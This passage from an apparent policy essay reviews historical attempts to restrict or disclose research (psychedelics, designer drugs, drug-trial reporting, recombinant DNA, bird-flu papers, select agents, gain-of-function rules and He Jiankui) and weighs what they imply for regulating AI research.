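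*A Systematic Review of Reporting Practices in Psychedelic Clinical Trials* describes the four trials of LSD for alcoholism that the National Institute of Mental Health funded between 1963 and 1968. Two of them gave patients the drug with no psychotherapy beyond occasional reassurance, and neither found a lasting benefit. Psychiatrists who used LSD to assist psychotherapy could reasonably reply that these two trials had not tested their treatment. In 2012 Krebs and Johansen pooled six early trials and found that LSD reduced problem drinking, at least for some months. Disappointing results are therefore a better explanation for the loss of enthusiasm than for the 27 years without an eligible paper.

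Schedule I probably did more to keep the research from returning. According to Reynolds's *A brief history of psychedelic research, from LSD to psilocybin*, the National Institute of Mental Health stopped funding studies of psychedelics as treatments after 1970, and permission to possess the drugs became nearly impossible to get. The research has been growing again for two decades, although psychedelics were still in Schedule I in May 2026 (National Law Review, *What the Marijuana Rescheduling Order Means for Psychedelics*, 2026). Charities began paying for studies and officials began approving them. Johns Hopkins University started a psilocybin programme in 2004. A licensing system can apparently act almost as a ban for a generation and then stop doing so without any change in the law.

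### Underground therapy

Some therapists carried on illegally. The best known is Leo Zeff, a Californian psychologist who kept giving patients LSD in secret. He later took up MDMA, which remained legal in the United States until 1985, and taught other therapists to use it. Myron Stolaroff, whose LSD foundation had lost its FDA permission in the 1960s, interviewed him for *The Secret Chief*. Stolaroff still withheld Zeff's name when the book came out in 1997, nine years after Zeff died.

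Nobody knows how many other therapists did the same. They had good reasons not to keep records, and those who later told their stories are unlikely to be typical. Their work was also closer to medical practice than to research, since they had no control groups and could not publish case reports without admitting to a crime.

MDMA is the best candidate for a discovery that passed from unofficial therapy into science. Therapists were using it in the 1970s, and in 1982 the chemist David Nichols began studying it at Purdue University, partly because he thought that similar drugs might help in psychotherapy. But this early therapeutic use was mostly legal. The therapists contributed a promising idea and some practical experience, but researchers still had to collect their own evidence that the therapy worked, and the first controlled trial came out only around 2010.

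### From the journals to the dealers

Knowledge moved much more easily from lawful research to illicit drug makers than the other way. In *Legal highs*, a short personal account published in *Nature* in 2011, Nichols describes how makers of recreational drugs used his papers. Between 1992 and 1997 his group published three papers on how rats responded to MTA, a relative of ecstasy that looked promising against depression. The rats responded to it as they did to ecstasy, and Nichols thinks this alone led somebody to make it into tablets for people. A knowledgeable reader could also have seen from the papers that MTA might be dangerous. By 2002 six people had died after taking it, though some had taken very large doses or other drugs as well.

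Nichols inferred how the makers of MTA had found it, but he later had more direct evidence that drug makers used his work. In 2010 a European maker of "legal highs", drugs too new for the law to cover, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Nichols's work was especially valuable to his business. Nichols recalled to Sanders in an interview for *Science News* that the man was quite open about searching the literature and insisted that what he did was legal.

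John Huffman, a chemist at Clemson University, had a similar experience on a larger scale. With funding from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, he made hundreds of compounds that act on the same brain receptors as cannabis, and published them so that other scientists could study those receptors. In the 2000s, manufacturers began spraying some of them on dried plants and selling the result as "Spice". The compounds' names began with Huffman's initials, so forensic chemists could easily trace them to his work.

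The papers could also be decades old. Mephedrone, which became popular in Britain as a legal high around 2009, first appeared in the scientific literature in 1929. Chemists at a Swiss drug company developed the nitazenes, a family of powerful opioids, as possible painkillers in the 1950s, but no country approved them as medicines. Illegal manufacturers started making them about sixty years later. Reuters reported in June 2026 that England and Wales had 195 deaths linked to nitazenes in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before.

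These makers fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". They could make a compound from a published account, but few could have run the animal studies needed to find which of thousands of compounds were worth making. Nichols suspects that their safety testing consisted of taking the drug to see whether it killed them. *Designer drugs* (Carroll, Lewin and colleagues, 2011) also describes clandestine chemists drawing on a literature that covers thousands of psychoactive substances and how to make them.

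Nichols once decided not to study or publish on a molecule he knew to be very toxic. He saw no way to change scientific publishing more generally, because nobody can know where research will lead. Withholding the MTA papers might have saved lives, but it would also have hidden a possible antidepressant and the warning signs in the rat data. Forensic laboratories also asked Nichols for samples when they suspected that one of his compounds had reached the street.

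### New drugs and blanket bans

When a government bans one compound, makers can switch to another that the law does not yet cover. The European Union Drugs Agency's (EUDA) *European Drug Report 2026* calls this a "reactive replacement strategy". The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) estimates that a new substance lasts less than two years on average in a national market. The following counts come from UNODC (2026), UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026*, and EUDA figures in Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe*.

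| New psychoactive substances | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to the UN system since it began, to August 2026 | 1,525 |
| On the global market in 2024 | 755 |
| Identified worldwide for the first time in 2024 | 118 |
| Under monitoring in Europe | 1,050 |
| First reported in Europe in 2025 | 50 |

These figures count kinds of drug, not how much of them people take. If makers replace each banned product with a new one, the total keeps rising even if sales stay flat. It also rises when more laboratories look for new drugs.

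Some governments have tried to stop the substitution by banning whole classes of compounds. Britain went furthest with its Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016, which banned the supply of nearly anything that alters a person's mental state, with exceptions such as alcohol and medicines. According to Andy Extance, a science journalist, more than 560 originally legal highs had appeared since the mid-2000s, and narrower British bans had covered only some of them. A 2018 Home Office review of the Act found that shops had largely stopped selling these drugs and fewer adults were using them. But street dealers had taken over some of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The ban seems to have reduced the market and driven part of it underground.

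Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. First reports of new substances in Europe have halved from about 100 in 2014. Worldwide, they reached a ten-year low in 2022 and then began to rise, according to UNODC's *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). Class-wide bans may have contributed to these falls, but so may changes in fashion, policing and reporting. China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class in 2021, and makers soon brought out a new family that fell outside the legal definition.

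Bans can also increase demand for untested drugs. Nichols and Fantegrossi think products containing synthetic cannabinoids would probably never have appeared if cannabis had been legal and easy to get. This is plausible, because few of the replacements seem better than the drugs they replace.

Broad bans can affect scientists who aren't involved in the trade. The editorial *Banning Psychoactive Substances* (2015) warned that the British bill could hinder psychiatric research, and the final Act exempted approved studies. In the United States, the DEA has proposed adding five more research compounds to Schedule I. A student campaign group, a drug developer and two early-career scientists have requested a hearing to oppose the plan, as the group explains in *Scientists Launch Legal Challenge to DEA's Proposed Psychedelic Scheduling* (2026). One of the scientists has spent about six years studying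 whether psychedelics can have their medical effects without causing hallucinations. Like the cryptographers of the 1990s, these researchers are opposing the restriction in public.

### What the black market sold

Drugs suit a black market well. Customers don't need to know chemistry to use a pill, they can judge its effects, and many buy again. The research behind the pill was free in university libraries, so makers had little reason to pay for unpublished results, and there is no sign of a regular trade in them. No government closed the journals, so this case can't show whether doing so would have created such a trade.

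Most of the psychiatrists who lost access to LSD seem to have given up the research. They needed hospitals, pure drugs and somewhere to publish, and an underground practice offered none of these. The people known to have worked illegally were mainly therapists, who had patients to treat, and manufacturers, who had customers.

The drug trade is therefore good evidence for the objection when the restriction covers an artefact such as model weights. Weights are even easier to supply than drugs, because anyone with the file can copy it almost for free, whereas a drug maker has to produce every batch.

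The evidence partly favours restraint in publishing papers. Open publication helped to supply the illegal market, so withholding some results might have slowed it. But withholding the 1929 and 1950s papers would have required foreseeing a use that was decades away, and nobody could recall the papers once illicit makers had found them.

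## Drug-company trials: secrecy without a ban, and rules that forced disclosure

No law stops a drug company from publishing a clinical trial, in which researchers test a treatment on people, but companies have often left disappointing trials unpublished. Their record shows how much research can stay secret even when nothing restricts publication, and how hard it is for a government to make companies disclose it.

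### What the regulator saw and what doctors read

A company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug in the United States. It has to register with the agency every trial it plans to use in its application, and specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. Later it submits the results and raw data, and the agency's statisticians run their own checks. The company therefore can't quietly drop a failed trial from the file or replace a disappointing outcome with a better one.

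*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with the medical journals. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, had once reviewed drugs for the FDA. His team found 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for an article on each trial. The FDA had judged some trials "questionable", often because the drug failed on the main outcome but did well on several others.

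| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive instead | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. The journals presented 11 trials as positive against the FDA's verdict, although the planned main outcome had shown no significant benefit. The articles on these trials put a more favourable result first, and nine of them left out the planned outcome.

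The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference in scores between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the spread of those scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo, so the benefit was real but smaller than the journals reported.

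The study can't show whether companies withheld the missing trials or journals rejected them. Some results also appeared in articles that combined several trials, but Turner and colleagues did not count those articles. Rejection by journals does not explain the 11 recast trials so easily, because somebody had to write the articles that recast them, although journals' preference for positive results may have encouraged this.

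Antidepressants are the best-documented example, but the review *Reporting bias in medical research* found similar cases in 40 conditions. It collected examples wherever it could find them, so it does not show how common the problem is.

### Rules to open the record

Congress called for a public registry of trials in 1997, which became ClinicalTrials.gov, but sponsors (the companies, universities or agencies responsible for trials) often ignored early registration laws. Scandals followed, including a $2.5 million lawsuit that GlaxoSmithKline settled in 2004 over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant Paxil increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*).

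Medical journals acted before Congress did. From 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient if they wanted to publish it in a member journal, as *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains. Registration discloses a trial's existence before anyone knows the results, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish them. The threat of being refused publication also has little effect on a sponsor who never intended to publish.

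A 2007 US law generally requires sponsors to post a summary of a trial's results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date, though Phase 1 trials, the earliest human tests, are exempt. The detailed rule came into force almost a decade later, in January 2017. The reporting duty at first covered only products that the FDA had approved for some use. It now applies whether or not the FDA ever approves the product, according to National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026).

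The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, also requires a public summary within a year of a trial's end. These rules put pressure on sponsors in different ways:

| Rule | What the sponsor must disclose | What the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | Plans, results and raw data, to officials | Access to the American market |
| Journal editors' rule, 2005 | The trial's existence and design, to the public | Publication in member journals |
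| US law of 2007 | Summary results, to the public | Money, through fines or withheld federal grants |
| EU regulation | Summary results, to the public | Penalties that each member state sets |

### Who obeys

The American law has worked poorly. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked the trials whose results were due under the full rule. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (41%) had reported on time and 1,523 had not reported at all by September 2019, according to Health Exec's *More than half of clinical studies fail to post results*. Compliance had not improved since July 2018. DeVito and colleagues blamed a lack of enforcement.

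In its latest estimate, *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results* (FDA, 2026), the agency estimated that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, compared with 36% in the 2019 data. The FDA did not say which years it had counted, so the difference may not be a real improvement. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

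Formal action is much rarer. By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. That is fewer than one formal notice for every 375 trials in the March reminders. The agency's own list, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, shows no fines against the eight recipients. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent two more letters in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex. When campaigners petitioned the FDA to impose fines, it refused but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

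Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the reminders, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some have, but Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020) reports that universities, hospitals and other non-industry sponsors were far more likely than companies to break the rule in DeVito's data. Sponsors with many trials also complied better than those with few. A large drug company has staff who deal with the FDA every week, while a professor running one trial may have nobody to help with the paperwork.

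Academic researchers also have a stronger reason to write an article than to fill in a registry. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had published articles on 69% of them but posted summary results for only 46%. The gap suggests that some registry entries are missing because of neglect, and that judging by the registry alone would overstate how much universities keep secret. It does not measure lawbreaking, because the law did not cover all of these trials.

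A national law also does not cover most foreign research. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 overdue trials without results on ClinicalTrials.gov, but American law required results for only four of those trials, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

### Did registration change the results?

Companies became more open about newer antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update of *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The share of negative trials with an article that matched the FDA's verdict rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% (7 of 15) for the newer ones. The inflation in the average effect halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

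The trials in that study offer weak evidence that registration helped. Eight of the 15 negative trials had a public registry number, and all eight were published in a journal, although two were presented as positive. Only one of the seven trials without a number was published. But five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect its developers' habits. Other pressures for openness also grew during the years when registration became more common.

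Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a much sharper change in publicly funded research. They studied 55 large trials supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which tested drugs and supplements, mostly for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 onwards, only 2 of 25 did. Researchers registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

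Registration could have this effect because it makes researchers choose their main outcome in advance. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% threshold is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Researchers who can choose their main outcome afterwards may choose that one. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so without registration, researchers might have claimed success in nearly half of them.

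The comparison is still weak evidence that registration caused the fall. With 55 trials, chance is an unlikely explanation for such a large drop, but every registered trial is also a recent one, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the drop equally well. Kaplan and Irvin found that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparisons probably weren't the cause. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, which would leave a new drug less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials. Very large trials also often fail to show a significant benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

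Nearly all large trials of this kind were published even before registration, so unpublished studies can't explain the change. If registration caused it, publicly funded scientists had been picking favourable outcomes, much as the antidepressant makers had.

### Visible to officials but not to the public

The FDA's files show that work can be closed to the public and still visible to a government. Companies gave the FDA their failed antidepressant trials because they could not sell the drugs otherwise, but they did not have to publish them. The FDA had complete results while doctors relied on journals that made the drugs look better than the full results did. The FDA approved Prozac in 1987, and Turner and colleagues published their comparison 20 years later.

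Officials can also release such files later. Turner's team used reviews of the eight older drugs that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. But when Kirsch and colleagues (2008) requested FDA data on six antidepressants for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, the files they received left out the average improvement in nine trials that had failed to show a significant benefit. They found the missing figures for four of those trials on GlaxoSmithKline's website.

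The FDA released more than 200 of its rejection letters in July 2025, with some trade secrets blacked out. An investment analyst told BioSpace in *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* (2026) that companies could no longer easily misrepresent why the agency had rejected a drug. For years before that, investors had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts.

Officials do not see everything either. A company that abandons a drug before seeking approval never submits the full application. Trials that begin after approval are not in the original file, although the FDA can order further studies and follow them up. Sponsors completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them, and published most of the results, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026). These sponsors may do better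 than sponsors in general because they have a product on the market and an agency asking about a particular study.

### How far this carries over to AI

A government could take the same approach to AI, restricting what laboratories publish but requiring them to report their methods and results confidentially. This would partly answer the objection that restricting publication hides the work from everyone, because officials would still know what the laboratories were doing. But other scientists would not have that information, so they could not correct a misleading public account as Turner and colleagues eventually did.

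But the FDA gets its information because it controls access to the market, and few agencies have that power over AI. A company may need the FDA's clearance to sell diagnostic software as a medical device, but in the United States it can usually release a general-purpose chatbot without asking any agency first. Some AI companies have promised to admit outside evaluators, but they can withdraw a voluntary promise.

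The licensing scheme for model releases that Mark and Scher consider easier to defend in court could give officials similar control, but it would miss models that a company keeps for itself. A drug earns almost nothing until patients can take it, whereas an AI company can profit from an unreleased model by using it to write software or do research. Officials who saw a model only when the company wanted to sell it might be months late. To see it earlier, they would have to monitor training, for example through the chips, as MIRI's treaty plan proposes.

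A reporting duty without control over sales or chips would probably work more like ClinicalTrials.gov. Its officials have a list of registered trials, a named person responsible for each and a fixed deadline, yet they still lack results for nearly a third of the trials that are probably required to report them. An AI regulator would find it harder to compile such a list, because a laboratory can begin an experiment on its own computers, while a drug trial has to recruit patients.

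## Biology: voluntary pauses, funding bans and secret experiments

Drug companies were free to run their trials, but in biology, scientists and governments have several times tried to stop the experiments themselves, which is closer to what MIRI's draft treaty would do to AI research. Most of these restraints applied only to people who agreed to follow them or who wanted government money, though some were backed by criminal law.

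### The 1974 pause and Biopreparat

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

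No one is known to have broken the pause. This is stronger evidence of compliance than the absence of known breaches usually is, because few laboratories could do the work and their members knew each other. Academics who broke the pause would also have wanted to publish eventually, and colleagues could then have asked when they did the experiments. But the pause was easy to obey because it lasted about seven months and did not affect most of biology.

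Researchers had more trouble with the rules that followed. From 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made its grant holders follow detailed safety guidelines. Private companies did not have to follow them, although many promised to. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to copy the rat gene for insulin, used biological material that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, and the breach became public some months later. In 1978 the Harvard group flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, because it could not get a secure enough laboratory in the United States to work with human DNA. The company Genentech built the human gene chemically, which the guidelines did not cover, and won the race to make human insulin.

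Meanwhile the Soviet Union was building the largest biological weapons programme known. Its main agency, Biopreparat, appeared to be civilian and employed 30,000 to 40,000 people in research institutes, pilot plants and factories. Its scientists engineered microbes to resist a range of antibiotics, a type of work that Berg's letter had asked scientists to postpone. In 1972 the Soviet government had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons but has no system for checking compliance.

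The Soviet Union created Biopreparat in April 1974, three months before Berg's letter, so the Western pause is unlikely to have been the reason for it. Historians usually attribute the decision largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted the country to catch up with Western molecular biology and persuaded its leaders that the new genetics had military uses. If this account is right, Western progress, which was visible through publication, influenced the decision. The pause could still have encouraged the programme later. No public document or testimony seems to show that the pause changed a Soviet decision, but the relevant Russian military archives are still closed.

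Biopreparat is much stronger evidence of how long a state can hide research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. By his account, it was ten times larger than they had suspected. Biopreparat's second-in-command, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed this after defecting in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the deception that year.

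The secret programme broke international law, but its scientists did not have to hide from their own police. Their government paid them, supplied their materials and punished anyone who talked, as the US government did on the Manhattan Project. An American biologist who wanted to defy Berg's letter had no such support.

### The bird-flu papers

In his letter, Berg asked scientists to postpone experiments but did not object to publishing results. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, a history of these debates, Western policymakers paid little attention to controlling knowledge in the life sciences before September 2001. Proposals focused on controlling access to dangerous germs. The biggest dispute over publishing a result came in 2011.

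In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each reported making a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. NIH had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

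That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the American government, asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board had no power to censor, but the journals were willing to consider cuts if officials could get the full version to the scientists and health agencies that needed it. Officials never found a workable way to do this, partly because of freedom-of-information and export laws.

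Experts meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. Both teams revised their manuscripts, and Fouchier explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June with their methods essentially intact. Redaction might not have protected much anyway, since Fouchier had already described his results at a conference and many reviewers and officials had read the papers.

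Dutch law gave Fouchier more trouble than the American board did. The Dutch government treated his manuscript as a description of sensitive technology and told him he needed an export licence to send it to *Science*. He first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest and received the licence in April. A Dutch court later ruled that he had needed it, but an appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds in 2015.

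In January 2012, while the papers were still on hold, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended until January 2013. Again, no breach has come to light. The signatories had good reasons to keep their word, since they had promised publicly and many depended on government money. The pause could not bind flu laboratories that had never signed.

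### Germs under licence

American controls on the germs themselves began with the case of Larry Wayne Harris. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts that in 1995 Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white-supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to buy three vials of plague bacteria from a supply house. Police found them unopened in his car. No law forbade him to own them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

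Congress responded in 1996 with controls on transferring a list of dangerous germs and toxins, called select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, it passed two more laws that also regulated possession. Laboratories had to register, and officials checked the background of everyone with access. Holding such material without a peaceful purpose could bring ten years in prison, but the laws left scientists free to publish.

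Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for signs that the laws had harmed research. They counted scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola and, for comparison, on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

| Organism | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | Papers per million dollars after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
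|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the *Klebsiella* figure reflects the general rise in the cost of such research, the cost of an anthrax paper rose about 3.7 times beyond that trend and that of an Ebola paper about 1.5 times. But Morse, who helped draft the original rules, points out that the study did not account for the type of research. Work on live animals in high-security laboratories is expensive under any rules. Funding for research on these organisms also grew after the attacks, and a sudden rise in grants temporarily lowers the number of papers per dollar because papers come out years later.

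The fields grew. More papers came out each year, more institutions took part, and new scientists joined, although they also left faster than *Klebsiella* researchers did. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased for Ebola. For anthrax it shrank, but only in research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, so the controls on live bacteria would not easily explain the decline. Dias and colleagues had expected research to concentrate around a few gatekeeper institutions, but it didn't. Money probably explains much of this. The government was paying for more of the research while restricting it, so anyone willing to do the paperwork could work legally and with good funding.

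Morse reports that more than one prominent scientist publicly gave up work on select agents, and that some curators may have destroyed their collections of microbes to avoid registering them. He regards much of this evidence as anecdotal. In a later survey, 93.4% of researchers working with select agents agreed that the agents should be regulated.

There is little sign that researchers worked in secret. Registered laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved theft. The Federation of American Scientists mentions four reported violations of the rule requiring advance permission for certain risky experiments, two of which led to fines of between $40,000 and $1 million. These figures cover people the authorities already knew, so they would not include someone who had never registered and who isolated a germ from nature, which a person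 with some training can do for many agents on the list. Registration can also fail to stop an insider, and investigators concluded that the spores in the 2001 letters had presumably come from a federal laboratory.

### Stopping the money

A government that doesn't want to ban an experiment can refuse to pay for it. Gain-of-function research makes a germ more dangerous or better at spreading. In October 2014 the American government paused new funding for such research on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. According to Francis Collins, then NIH's director, the pause halted 21 projects, and the agency later let ten of them resume. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a review process for such proposals.

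In mid-2014, some months before the pause, the NIH began a grant to an American charity, EcoHealth Alliance, which passed money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. The pause therefore cannot have created the partnership, though critics often cite this money as evidence that the pause pushed such research to China. Whether some of the work should have stopped under the pause is a separate question about enforcement.

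Stem cell research is a better test of whether restrictions move research abroad. Since 1996 American law has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos, including the derivation of new embryonic stem cell lines. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing lines. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* scored the laws of the countries that American researchers collaborated with, giving looser rules lower scores. The United States scored 2. From 1998 to 2008, partner countries averaged 1.80 for work on deriving new lines, compared with 1.93 for work in an unrestricted field.

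The study concludes that American researchers used partners abroad to get round the limits at home. The gap is in the direction that conclusion predicts, and the partners' average moved closer to the American score after 2005, when conditions at home improved. But the derivation average comes from a sample of only 37, which varies so widely that chance could easily produce a gap of 0.13. Some researchers may well have moved part of their work abroad, but these numbers are weak evidence that they did.

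#### The 2025 order

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research", *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). Its timing caused some confusion because universities had prepared for a different oversight policy due to start the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

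In the meantime, NIH's *Implementation Update*, its first notice under the order, asked grant holders to search their own work for anything dangerous. A second notice (NIH, 2025) refused all exceptions and extended the search to unfunded collaborations. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, including at least 22 on tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV. In a letter, NIH's deputy director flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

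Those totals do not measure how much dangerous research was under way. According to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious-disease institute had taken projects they judged not to qualify off the list, and the deputy director ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Some scientists therefore had to stop work that NIH specialists considered outside the order.

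The permanent rules came in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They ban federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of, for example, making a germ more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent body reviews borderline projects. Scientists whose work unexpectedly falls into the banned category must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and notes that it rules out work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign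 collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities instead of risking a ban on useful work.

The policy covers researchers and institutions that receive or apply for federal life-science money. A company or private institute that does neither can legally carry on the research. The U.S. government "strongly" encourages it to set up equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may count against it in later funding applications, but according to a footnote, stopping all such research would need new legislation. Institutions that take federal money, unlike those that don't, must also report their privately funded work in these categories every year, and officials will treat the reports as confidential business information. This is similar to the FDA's position with drug trials.

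For journals, the policy only suggests that editors might review such manuscripts more strictly. It does not cover purely computational work unless the work involves a country or organisation on a government list of concern.

It is too early to know how researchers will respond, because agencies did not plan to apply the policy until mid-November 2026. No project seems to have publicly moved abroad or to a private funder because of the order. Scientists are already leaving the United States, however. The Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* (2026) describes a specialist in seafood and climate who went to Finland and a government scientist who went to Britain, and reports that physics doctoral graduates of 2025 left at the highest rate in 30 years. Their reasons were delayed grants and political pressure on science in general. These other causes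 will make it harder to tell whether the order itself leads American virologists to move abroad.

### He Jiankui's secret

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV. Edits to an embryo can pass to later generations, and an international summit of scientists had declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to attempt this in patients until it was safe and had broad public support. Chinese health rules from 2003 forbade it but carried no specific criminal penalty.

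Investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had raised his own money, forged an ethics approval and recruited eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018. Each of the men had HIV, which would normally have barred the couple from fertility treatment in China, so the team had other men take the blood tests in their place. Some of the doctors involved did not know what they were helping with.

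He was much more open with colleagues abroad. Michael Deem of Rice University, his former supervisor, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when couples gave their consent. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018, replied that he disapproved and asked He not to keep him informed. Three Stanford faculty members knew of his intentions, and the university later cleared them of taking part. Several of these people warned him against it, but none made the matter public. Although his plans violated a scientific norm, they had nobody to report him to.

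He Jiankui's team entered the study in a Chinese trial registry on 8 November, after the twins' birth. A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and revealed the secret experiment on 25 November. The Associated Press, which had been talking to He for weeks, published its own story within hours. He Jiankui released videos that he had already recorded, and three days later he defended the work at a summit in Hong Kong.

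He Jiankui very probably never meant to keep the work secret for long, because he wanted credit for being first. He had hired an American publicist, briefed reporters and submitted a paper to *Nature*. The reporter who broke the story made it public perhaps only a few days early. Nobody could stop him because he hid the work until the babies were born, and he seems to have expected that success would win people over.

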